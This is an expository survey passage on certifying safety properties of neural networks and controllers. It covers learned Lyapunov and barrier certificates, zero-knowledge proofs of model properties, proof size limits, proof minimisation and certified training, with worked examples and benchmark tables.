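A counter moving along a row of squares, numbered 0 to 4, shows how this gives a probability. The counter starts on square 1, the target is square 0 and square 4 is unsafe. At each step it moves down one square with probability 3/4 or up one with probability 1/4. The function V equals 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on squares 0 to 4, in that order. From square 1, where V is 1, the expected next value is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.875, a decrease of an eighth. V also falls by an eighth of its value on average from squares 2 and 3.

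V starts at 1 and its average never rises, so it reaches 8 with a probability of at most 1/8. A higher probability would push the average above 1. The counter can't stay between the two ends forever, because V's expected value would keep falling by at least 0.125 per step and eventually become negative. The counter therefore reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 7/8.

The same argument gives a bound for every other square. From square 2, where V is 2, the probability of failure is at most 2/8. So a recipient who has the function can see how the risk depends on the starting point, which the single number p doesn't show.

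These are only lower bounds on the probability of success, and they depend on the choice of V. The true probability from square 1 is 97.5%. If V grows by a factor of 2.9 per square instead of 2, it still falls on average, and the bound rises to about 96%. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves an exponentially tighter bound for a given V by using the proportion by which V is expected to shrink at each step.

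The method cannot certify a probability of 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1. This limit arises because V has to fall only on average, so a run can still climb back to a higher level. A Lyapunov function prevents this by falling at every step, but random disturbances usually make that requirement impossible to meet.

### Training a certificate function

For simple systems, an engineer can guess V or h, as in the examples above. For harder systems, the classical method divides the states into a grid and computes a value for each cell. With six variables and 100 divisions per variable, the grid has a trillion cells. Many researchers therefore train a neural network as the certificate function, and then have to prove that it meets the conditions everywhere, not only on the training examples.

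Programs that learn certificates usually work in a loop. A training program proposes a function in the form of a neural network, a second program searches for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions, and the first retrains the network with that state among its examples. The loop ends when a solver proves that no violations remain. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) covers this work for Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics, which show that different runs of a system draw closer together.

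Yang and colleagues run the loop for networks that mark a set of states as safe under a fixed controller. A marked state counts as a violation if it breaks the safety constraint or if the controller leads from it out of the marked set. A solver finds only one violation per run, and a network usually has many after its first training. They therefore begin with a faster search that follows the slope of the function from 1,000 states at a time, and call the solver only when this search finds almost no violations.

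The choice of repair matters. Suppose the network marks only 0 and 3 litres as safe in the water tank. The pump takes the level from 3 to 6, which is outside the set, so 3 is a violation. Removing 3 makes 0 a violation, since the pump takes the level from 0 to 3, and removing 0 leaves nothing. An empty set meets both conditions but is worthless. The better repair is to add 6, which is an acceptable level and leads back to 3. Yang and colleagues found that marked sets tended to shrink in this way during training, and some disappeared. They countered this by encouraging the network to include acceptable states that enter the set in one step.

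They tested the method on Cersyve-9, their own benchmark of nine control tasks. The solver has to cover the whole state space, whereas many earlier benchmarks cover only small changes to an image. VNN-COMP has since adopted the benchmark under the name cersyve, and Ladner and colleagues included it in the 2026 contest.

| Task | State variables | Repair time (s) | Final proof (s) | Safe states kept |
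|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 28.5 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31.4 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175.0 | 11.6 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 184.7 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 55.3 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83.3 | 171.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 321.7 | 48.2 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 333.7 | 311.9 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 853.8 | 5.5 | 40% |

All nine runs ended with a proof. The last column estimates, from random samples, what share of the states that are safe under the controller belong to the proved set. For the robot arm this is only 40%, so a filter based on the certificate would intervene in many safe states. The arm also needed 15 calls to the solver before one succeeded.

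The robot dog task shows why the final proof is useful. An earlier team had trained a similar network for this task without verifying it and used it as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network marked as safe, even though the run from that state violated the constraint. Their own network marked the state as unsafe. But for this task and five others, they replaced the true dynamics with a neural network model trained on sample movements, so their proofs apply to that model.

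### Training the controller at the same time

The loop can also change the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's certificate requires that a suitable action exist in every state. They prove that it does by training a second network to supply one, so the recipient gets a working controller along with the certificate.

They first train the controller to imitate a standard method that works well near the equilibrium, because starting both networks from random weights often fails. They then train V for this controller, and finally train both together. On two tasks, each with two state variables, every design of V succeeded in all five runs, except one that failed once on the pendulum. The average total time ranged from 73 to 359 seconds.

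Neural networks weren't always the best choice for V. For the pendulum, the best network certified an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a quadratic function. For the path-following vehicle, the quadratic function certified 56, compared with 24 for the best network, and took about half as long. A recipient might prefer the quadratic function regardless of which certifies more, since with two variables it has only three coefficients.

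Žikelić and colleagues also train both networks together. Their solver checks the expected decrease at grid points and covers the gaps between them with Lipschitz constants, which earlier gave a safe radius around an image. Within three hours per task, they certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding collisions with two obstacles.

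A second experiment started from poorly trained controllers. The loop failed on all three tasks when it could change only V. When it could also change the controller, it certified 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Searching for a certificate thus improved two controllers, although the method needs a reasonable controller to start from.

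### How far does this scale?

Proofs take much longer for more complicated machines. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that V decreases took less than a second for a pendulum. For an industrial robot arm, it took between 5 and 10 hours on a graphics processor and more than 12 hours on an ordinary processor.

High dimension also makes training harder. A disc fills 79% of the smallest square around it, but a ball in six dimensions fills only 8% of its box, and in ten dimensions 0.25%. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes the same effect for the states from which a controller can reach its equilibrium. Random samples almost never land among them, so the training data includes very few of the states that matter. The paper's method searches for these states and enlarges the training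 region as it goes.

Repeated repair can be slow even in small systems. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that FOSSIL, an earlier tool, often needs many rounds of training and checking, with up to 1,000 passes over the data in each. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses three search methods to find violations before using a solver.

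Li and colleagues add that a function trained only on violations may be hard to verify even when it is correct. They recommend certified training, which directly improves the solver's guaranteed bounds and not just the function's values at sample points. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) does this by dividing the states into regions and splitting those where the bounds are still too loose. An earlier team needed 8.9 hours to verify one controller for a simplified quadrotor. Li and colleagues report that certified training on a quadrotor task produced a model five times as fast to verify as one trained on violations. For systems with continuous random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) still puts the limit of such training at five dimensions.

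These times matter to the recipient as well as the developer. Anyone can evaluate V or h at one state, but the conditions cover infinitely many states, so to confirm them the recipient must either run a solver again or check a separate proof, such as a set of Farkas vectors.

Using the function is much easier than checking it, because a filter needs only its value and slope at the current state. If the system reaches a state where h is positive but no permitted action meets the condition, that state is a counterexample to the certificate. By then, however, the system may be too close to danger for detecting this to help.

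## Can a certificate be made to reveal only the verdict?

The recipient has to see the toy network's weights to check its three-leaf certificate, because the check involves multiplying equations that contain them. Many suppliers won't allow that, because weights are valuable trade secrets. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons to hide them: an attacker who has the weights can design better attacks, and weights can leak information about the training data. Its example is a hospital whose model predicts patients' risk levels. Publishing the weights might breach US health-privacy rules, but a customer still wants proof that a typo in the reported symptoms won't change a prediction.

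Counterexamples carry a different risk. Until the developer repairs the network, anyone who has the violating input can make the network fail.

Zero-knowledge proofs address both problems. They let the checker verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else the checker could not have computed itself.

### What it means to learn nothing

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) observe in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that a proof usually contains "more knowledge than the mere fact" that the theorem is true. For example, the obvious way to prove that a graph has a route visiting every point exactly once is to show the route, but this gives the recipient the route as well as the fact that one exists.

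They replace the written proof with a conversation between a prover, here the supplier, and a checker that can ask questions and flip coins. The checker must run in polynomial time. The conversation is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest supplier almost always convinces the checker.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no supplier has more than a tiny chance of convincing the checker, whatever it sends and however much computing power it has.

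A third condition, zero knowledge, requires that a program called the simulator can produce records of the conversation without the supplier's help. The simulator may use the fact that the statement is true, but not the supplier's secret, and no efficient test may distinguish its records from real ones. Because the recipient could run the simulator alone, the real conversation doesn't let them compute anything new.

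### A secret square root

One of their protocols uses arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. Let that number be 77. The supplier claims that 23 is a square, and secretly knows that 10 is a root, since 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. (Anyone can find this root by trial. For a number hundreds of digits long with unknown prime factors, nobody has published an efficient method.) Each round has three steps:

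1. The supplier picks a random number that shares no factor with 77, say 6, and sends its square, 36.
2. The checker flips a coin and announces the result.
3. On heads, the supplier sends 6, and the checker confirms that 6² is 36. On tails, the supplier sends 6 × 10 = 60, and the checker confirms that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder, 58.

Dividing the tails answer by the heads answer gives a root of 23 (here, 60/6 = 10), so if 23 had no root, the supplier could not have both answers ready. The supplier has to send the first number before it sees the coin, so a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

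The simulator doesn't have the root, but it can guess the coin flip in advance. If it guesses heads, it picks a number and sends its square. If it guesses tails, it picks the final answer first, say 5, and works backwards to a first number of 58, because 58 × 23 leaves the same remainder as 5². The record "58, tails, 5" passes the check although nobody used the root. When the guess is wrong, the simulator discards the round and tries again, so each round takes two attempts on average.

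The recipient therefore can't use a record of this conversation to convince anyone else, because a third party can't tell whether the first number came before the coin flip. A common remedy is to replace the coin flips with bits that a scrambling function computes from the supplier's own messages, which turns the conversation into a single file that anyone can check. The guarantee then usually holds only against suppliers with limited computing power. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives "arguments", as opposed to "proofs", as the standard name for interactive systems with this weaker kind of soundness.

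The simulator also has to work for checkers that break the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with a protocol for the opposite claim, that a number y has no root. The checker secretly squares a random number and either multiplies the square by y or leaves it unchanged. It then sends the result to the supplier and asks which it did. A supplier who knows the prime factors can always tell if y has no root, but can only guess if y has one, because both results are then random squares. An honest checker already knows each answer, so it learns nothing beyond the verdict. But a dishonest one could send 42 instead and find out whether 42 is a square, which it may not be able to compute efficiently itself. They give a more elaborate protocol that prevents this.

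### Knowledge as the ability to compute

The numbers 77 and 23 already determine the root, so in one sense the recipient had it from the start. But they had no practical way to compute it. By this definition, a certificate conveys more than a verdict only if it lets the recipient compute something in reasonable time that they could not compute before. A certificate that conveys a lot to one recipient can therefore convey nothing beyond the verdict to another who has a faster method.

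The definition doesn't protect the verdict itself, and several verdicts together can reveal more than one. A customer who may ask for a zero-knowledge proof at any radius can find the true radius around an image by repeatedly halving the search interval, as in the earlier search with a solver. A supplier who wants to keep the network's behaviour secret has to limit customers' questions as well as hide the proofs.

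Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, proved that every statement with a short, quickly checkable certificate has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. This covers any safety property that has a reasonably short certificate, so in principle a supplier could convince a customer that the property holds without disclosing the certificate. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) cites systems that do this for proofs that a logical formula is unsatisfiable and for theorems in Lean. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could convince experts that they have one while revealing only an upper limit on its length.

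That example also involves a claim about what the prover knows. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge. The square-root protocol is one, because a supplier who can answer both heads and tails for the same first number has enough information to calculate the root. Anyone who could rewind such a supplier and flip the coin again could extract the root.

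The difference matters when existence is obvious. Some network surely gets 99% on a given public test, since a network could memorise the answers, but a customer wants to know whether this supplier has one. Similarly, a tester who has found an input that breaks a public network could prove this to a regulator without revealing the input to anyone.

### Committing to the weights

To prove something about a secret network, the supplier first publishes a commitment, a string computed from the weights. The commitment must be hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning the supplier can't later produce different weights that match it. Every later proof refers to the network whose weights produced that string.

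The simplest claim to prove is that the committed network returned a particular answer for a particular input. The recipient learns where the answer came from, but not whether it is correct. Producing such a proof is still slow for large language models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM takes 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one inference of a model with 13 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes a preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token (roughly a word or part of one) for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the preprint doesn't describe its experimental setup.

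Many such proofs together can support a claim about a test set. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, combine them into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. This prevents the supplier from inventing a score but not from training the model on the test questions, so the recipient should choose the questions after the supplier has committed to the weights. *OATH* (2024) audits a sample of the queries that a deployed model has answered, to test whether it treats demographic groups equitably.

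*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies a claim about a whole region of inputs, the kind of claim closest to the safety properties in earlier sections. The supplier gives each customer a certified radius with their decision. Changing a sensitive feature such as gender doesn't change the result, as long as the customer's other details change by no more than this radius. The supplier also proves that the decision came from the committed weights, so it can't use a fair network for the certificate and another for the decision.

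| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Region around one query | about 100 | 1.2 minutes | 43.5 KB | Yadav and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues |
| OATH | Sample of answered queries | 42.5 million | 115 days (estimate) | not given | Zhang and colleagues |
| FairZK | All data with given statistics | 47 million | 5.7 minutes | 1,175 MB | Zhang and colleagues |
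| PANDA | Region around one input | 2.9 million | 3.8 minutes | 17 MB | Zhong and colleagues |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. Where researchers measured checking, it was much faster, taking seconds for FairProof, about 10 seconds for PANDA and 16 for FairZK.

### How PANDA hides a robustness proof

In PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, the supplier first runs CROWN, a bound-propagation method, outside the zero-knowledge proof. The proof covers only the check of CROWN's result, which saves a lot of computation because checking the result is easier than finding it.

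Secrecy affects even small steps. CROWN bounds each neuron's function between two straight lines over a range of inputs. Some networks use an S-shaped function instead of ReLU. Four well-chosen points are enough to show that a line stays above such a curve over the whole range, though a few random points are not. This is because the gap between line and curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope, which happens in at most two places. But stating which of these places fall inside the range would reveal something about the range, and so about the weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter test that takes the same form in every case.

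For the network in the table, CROWN alone takes 0.44 seconds, so secrecy makes the supplier's work take about 500 times as long. The real slowdown would be larger, because the implementation uses versions of its cryptographic components that don't hide anything. Its developers estimate that the hiding versions would multiply the proving time by a small constant.

The proof also concerns a quantised network, because these methods work with whole numbers. Zhong and colleagues tested how much the rounding matters but did not prove a limit on its effect. They report that another system, Azkaban, guarantees soundness despite rounding, but that its proving is slower and its proofs are larger.

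Most of these systems disclose more than the verdict. PANDA and FairZK reveal the number and size of the network's layers, although a supplier could disguise these with dummy neurons. FairProof reveals how many boundaries between the network's linear pieces its search crossed. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that also hides the architecture.

The customer may also have private data, such as the medical record they want to test. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the customer and supplier compute the robustness bounds jointly, in 0.1 to 200 seconds, without either seeing the other's data. But as Zhong and colleagues point out, this method assumes that the supplier follows the protocol, and outsiders can't verify the result.

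### A sound proof of a weak statement

FairZK can handle the largest networks in the table partly because it proves something easier. Its fairness score is an upper bound on the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The supplier computes this score from the weights and a few statistics about the groups, such as the difference between their average incomes, without running the network on anybody's data.

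Every score that Zhang and colleagues report for their trained models is above 1, the largest possible difference between two rates, so none of the scores is useful as an upper limit on that difference. For one network that predicts income, the measured difference between men and women was 0.138 and the score was 98.37. The researchers propose using the score to compare networks instead, and among the three networks they trained for each dataset, lower scores did go with smaller differences. The cryptography guarantees that the supplier calculated the score correctly, but only these experiments suggest that the score measures fairness.

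### Models that prove their own answers

A supplier can also keep the weights secret without cryptography by proving that individual answers are correct instead of proving properties of the network. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train models to give an answer and then convince a fixed checker, through an interactive proof, that the answer is right. A model is β-self-proving if the checker accepts with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right at least β − s of the time.

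The model's success rate is an average over inputs, but the checker's soundness holds for every input and every model, including a malicious one. The customer therefore doesn't need to know anything about the network.

They tested this on a transformer with 6.3 million parameters that computes greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of coefficients like those in the first section's example of 21 and 15, and the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

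| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, more than a third of the answers were correct but unproved, so a rejection was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. The method also needs a checker for the task, and in these experiments each task needed its own model.

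General-purpose models can now attempt such proofs without special training. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, gave ten of them 100 tasks, each with a protocol and a checker. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 62 over three runs, including 21 of the 40 that required several rounds of messages. In eight of those 40, it found the right method but did not pass the checker.

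These proofs need not be zero-knowledge, since the divisor model reveals its coefficients. It does keep the weights private, but a proof that one answer is correct does not show how the network behaves on other inputs.

### What the recipient gives up

A recipient of the ordinary three-leaf certificate could test other positive output ranges by rerunning the checker, but with a zero-knowledge version they have to ask the supplier each new question. They also have to return to the supplier when the network is retrained, because the new weights no longer match the commitment. The recipient can't use a hidden barrier function as a safety filter, because they can't evaluate it. They also can't look for the neurons that a proof relies on and discover, for example, that an image classifier responds to the background.

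A zero-knowledge proof also makes it harder to notice that a property is badly chosen. A network that gives every applicant the same answer is perfectly fair by FairProof's measure, and also perfectly robust. Someone with the weights or an ordinary proof might notice that the answer never changes, but the zero-knowledge proof would look like any other. The recipient can guard against this particular failure by also requiring a proof that the same committed network is accurate.

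PANDA's checker is also more complicated than one for Farkas vectors. It relies on a cryptographic library and on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the supplier to solve.

The supplier and recipient can recover some of what they lose by agreeing to prove a more informative statement. FairProof discloses a radius, which is more useful than a yes. For the toy network, the supplier could hide the weight of −2 and prove that y is always 0 for the permitted inputs, instead of proving that y is never between 0.25 and 0.5.

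## Which networks can be certified, and how large do the proofs get?

ACAS Xu networks have only 300 ReLUs, and a counterexample for one consists of five numbers, but the safety proofs that Isac and colleagues checked in 2022 averaged about 13,000 leaves. A supplier who wants to hand over such a proof, or keep it private with a zero-knowledge protocol, must first produce and store it.

### Why safety proofs can be long

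A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow at most polynomially with the size of the question.) The question "Does this network have a violating input?" is in NP because a violating input serves as the certificate. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. For a safe network the answer is "no", so if every safe ReLU network had a short safety proof that could be checked quickly, the question would also be in coNP.

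Deciding whether a network has a violating input is NP-complete, so every other question in NP translates into it efficiently. In the SAT ReLU problems in VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues describe them, a logical formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs, and a violating input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If every safe network had a short safety proof, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof too, and so would every "no" answer to a question in NP. Isac and colleagues conclude that finding polynomial-size proofs for all UNSAT answers amounts to proving NP = coNP, a major open problem.

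If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, some safe networks have no short proof in any format that a fast checker could verify, but the theory doesn't identify which networks these are.

### A tree with 538 billion leaves

A small example shows how case splitting becomes unmanageable. A network has three inputs, each between 0 and 1. For each input x, it computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. One output, p, is the sum of these three values, and the other, t, is the sum of the inputs. p cannot be 0 while t is 1.5, because p is 0 only when every input is 0 or 1, and then t is a whole number.

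A proof tree that splits on ReLUs must reach this conclusion case by case. When p is 0, making a ReLU inactive forces its x to 0, and making it active forces x to 1. Before the split, the linear constraints allow any x from 0 to 1. A branch therefore ends in a contradiction only when two inputs are fixed at 1, which makes t at least 2, or at 0, which makes t at most 1. The complete tree has 6 leaves.

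With 41 inputs and a target of 20.5, each branch needs 21 ones or 21 zeros before it can end, so the tree has about 538 billion leaves. This count assumes the tightest valid linear limits on each undecided ReLU, and looser limits can't make the tree smaller. Tightening bounds between splits ends each branch one step earlier, but the tree still has about 138 billion leaves.

The same property has a short proof if the checker also accepts a rule about whole numbers. The proof considers two cases for each input to show that it is 0 or 1, then uses the fact that 41 whole numbers can't add up to 20.5. Yang and colleagues benefited similarly from adding a counting rule to their checker for binarised networks. But if NP and coNP differ, no fixed set of quickly checkable rules will keep every proof short.

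Trained networks are usually much easier to certify than the worst case. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, with about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, but the proofs needed only thousands of leaves because bounds determine the states of many ReLUs before the solver has to split on them.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, researchers could say more about the worst case by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three variables per clause is satisfiable. Since hard formulas translate into networks of roughly proportional size, the hypothesis implied that some networks take time exponential in their number of ReLUs to verify.

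OpenAI's AI then refuted the hypothesis with a proof that Lean accepted. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The lower bounds for network verification that relied on the hypothesis could still be true, but they are now unsupported.

P versus NP remains open, and verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete. A running time of 2^√n is less than exponential but still impractical, since 10,000 variables would require 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The new algorithms also work on formulas, and translating a network into a formula makes the problem much larger. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and the formula would have to encode the arithmetic for each of them bit by bit. An algorithm that is subexponential in hundreds of thousands of logical variables need not be faster than trying all the states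 of 300 ReLUs. I do not expect the refutation by itself to make any solver in VNN-COMP faster.

It has even less effect on the size of the proofs that solvers now produce. The figure of 538 billion leaves comes from counting the branches and doesn't depend on any hypothesis. In principle there may be a gain, because if one of the new algorithms makes no random choices, a log of its run on an unsatisfiable formula is a certificate of less than exponential length. People usually object to logs because someone still has to prove the program correct, but that objection doesn't apply to an algorithm with a machine-checked correctness proof. Such a log could nevertheless be far too long to use.

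### Throwing away unused steps

Marabou's certificates contain unnecessary material because the solver records every bound it deduces from a ReLU as a lemma, even if no leaf uses it. In 2025, Isac and colleagues developed a way to remove the unused lemmas while the solver runs.

The method traces the bounds in each Farkas vector back to their source, an idea PICID later adapted. It can delete any lemma that this trace doesn't reach.

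It then uses the slack in each contradiction to drop lemmas. Suppose the largest possible total at a leaf is −2, and one term relies on a lemma that lowered a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. If the variable has a coefficient of 1, restoring the old limit raises the total to −1. This is still negative, so the contradiction holds without the lemma. The method starts with the lemmas that contribute least, since it can drop more of those before the slack runs out. It also avoids using slack to drop a lemma that another part of the proof depends on.

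The table shows averages for the version that minimises each vector separately, on queries that every version solved. Proof size is the number of vectors for leaves and lemmas.

| Networks | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | +11% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | +7% |
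| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | +24% |
| Wine classification | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −2% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +5% |
| Sentence filters | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +2% |

The largest average reduction is 82.5%, a factor of just under six, which is less than the order of magnitude stated in the paper's conclusion. The reduction can still determine whether a certificate is worth having. For the digit classifier, checking a proof originally took longer on average than finding it (1,633 seconds against 1,278), but after minimisation checking took about a sixth of the solving time.

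Smaller proofs also need less memory. With 16 gigabytes, the original version solved 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. The version that only traces dependencies never ran out. It solved 151 queries and hit the five-hour time limit on the other 29.

None of this removes any leaves from the tree, because every branch still needs its own contradiction. The tree for the 41 inputs would have as many leaves after minimisation as before.

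### Proving a smaller network safe

A more radical approach is to shrink the network before proving anything, as Bassan and colleagues did to speed up their explanations. Suppose an output is y = 3a + b + c − 5d, where, for the permitted inputs, a is at least 1, b and c are always 0, and d lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Together b, c and d contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so we can replace all three neurons with an unknown constant from that range. In the smaller network y is at least 3 − 0.55 = 2.45. If the property to prove is that y stays positive, it holds in the smaller network and must therefore hold in the original.

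*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* turns this into a certificate with two parts. One proves that the smaller network is safe, which existing solvers can do with Farkas vectors. The other proves that the smaller network allows every output of the original, which a checker can confirm layer by layer from the neurons' ranges and weights.

The smaller network may also allow outputs that the original never produces. If the solver finds a violation that doesn't occur in the original network, the verifier restores some neurons and tries again. The verifier can use any fast solver during this search, and it needs to produce a proof only once it finds a smaller network that is safe.

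The paper predicts much smaller proofs, because fewer neurons usually mean fewer splits, which minimisation can't achieve. But it presents the method as work in progress and reports no measurements. The reduction will depend on how many neurons vary little enough to merge, and on whether the proof of the second part stays small.

### What solvers can handle now

The networks in VNN-COMP 2026 range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows a selection.

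| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Image generators with a discriminator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min on average |
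| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 min on average |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. The number of neurons that remain undecided over the input region matters more, and for a large network that region is often tiny. In some of the VGGNet16 problems, a single pixel can change. In another set of problems, which uses indoor-robot classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters, the camera can move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees.

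Even when two networks compute the same function, one can be harder to verify than the other. The contest makes old problems hard again with ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that more of its neurons are undecided but its outputs stay the same. A recipient therefore can't tell from a solver's timeout whether the network behaves in a complicated way or only has weights that make it hard to verify.

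Memory also limits which networks can be certified, because bound propagation usually has to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds into the memory of one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from training large models to spread this work over several processors.

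Solvers that also produce checkable proofs can't handle networks as large. For their minimisation experiments, Isac and colleagues used every VNN-COMP set that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. The largest network in those sets had 1,750 ReLUs.

### Training a network so that someone can verify it

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers on individual examples. Adversarial training searches for a small change to each example that causes an error, and trains on the changed version. Certified training, which also helped with Lyapunov functions, penalises the network if the solver's bounds don't rule out an error for every permitted change.

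Training computes the bounds many times, so they have to be quick to compute, and quick bounds are loose. Suppose two neurons, a and b, always equal each other near a certain image, with values between 0 and 1, and the margin of the correct class is 1 + 2a − 2b. The true margin there is always 1. Interval bound propagation keeps a separate range for each neuron, so it combines a = 0 with b = 1 and gives a lower limit of −1. Training then penalises the network for an error that can't happen, and one way to avoid the penalty is to shrink both weights from 2 to below 1. If the difference between a and b helps to classify other images, the network gets worse at those.

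A set of problems that Konstantin Kaulen proposed for VNN-COMP 2026 shows this trade-off in six image classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly classified images for which the solver α,β-CROWN also proved that no permitted change alters the answer. The size of the permitted change is given in brightness levels out of 255, and the solver had 1,000 seconds per image.

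| Images | Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

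Good ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. The networks trained to withstand changes of 8 levels get about 57%, and the solver could certify only about 35%. Few developers would give up that much accuracy for certified robustness unless a wrong answer had very serious consequences.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. Because of these time-outs, you can't tell from the first two rows whether the wide or the normal network is more robust. The wide network has higher standard accuracy but lower certified accuracy, which makes it look less robust. But if all the queries that timed out were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the normal network's would be 72.6%.

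### What has anyone proved about a language model?

The sentence filters in VNN-COMP are the most practical case, but the proofs cover a small classifier that runs alongside the language model, not the language model itself. One filter detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical queries. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is reduced to 30 numbers before it reaches the filter. Each filter has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs.

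For each problem, the designers generate rewordings of a sentence and draw the smallest box around their points. The solver must prove that the filter gives the right class everywhere in the box. A proof covers the infinitely many points between the rewordings, but it does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. With minimisation, Marabou produced UNSAT proofs for 219 of the 1,080 problems within 2 gigabytes of memory, so some of these filters' guarantees can come with a full certificate.

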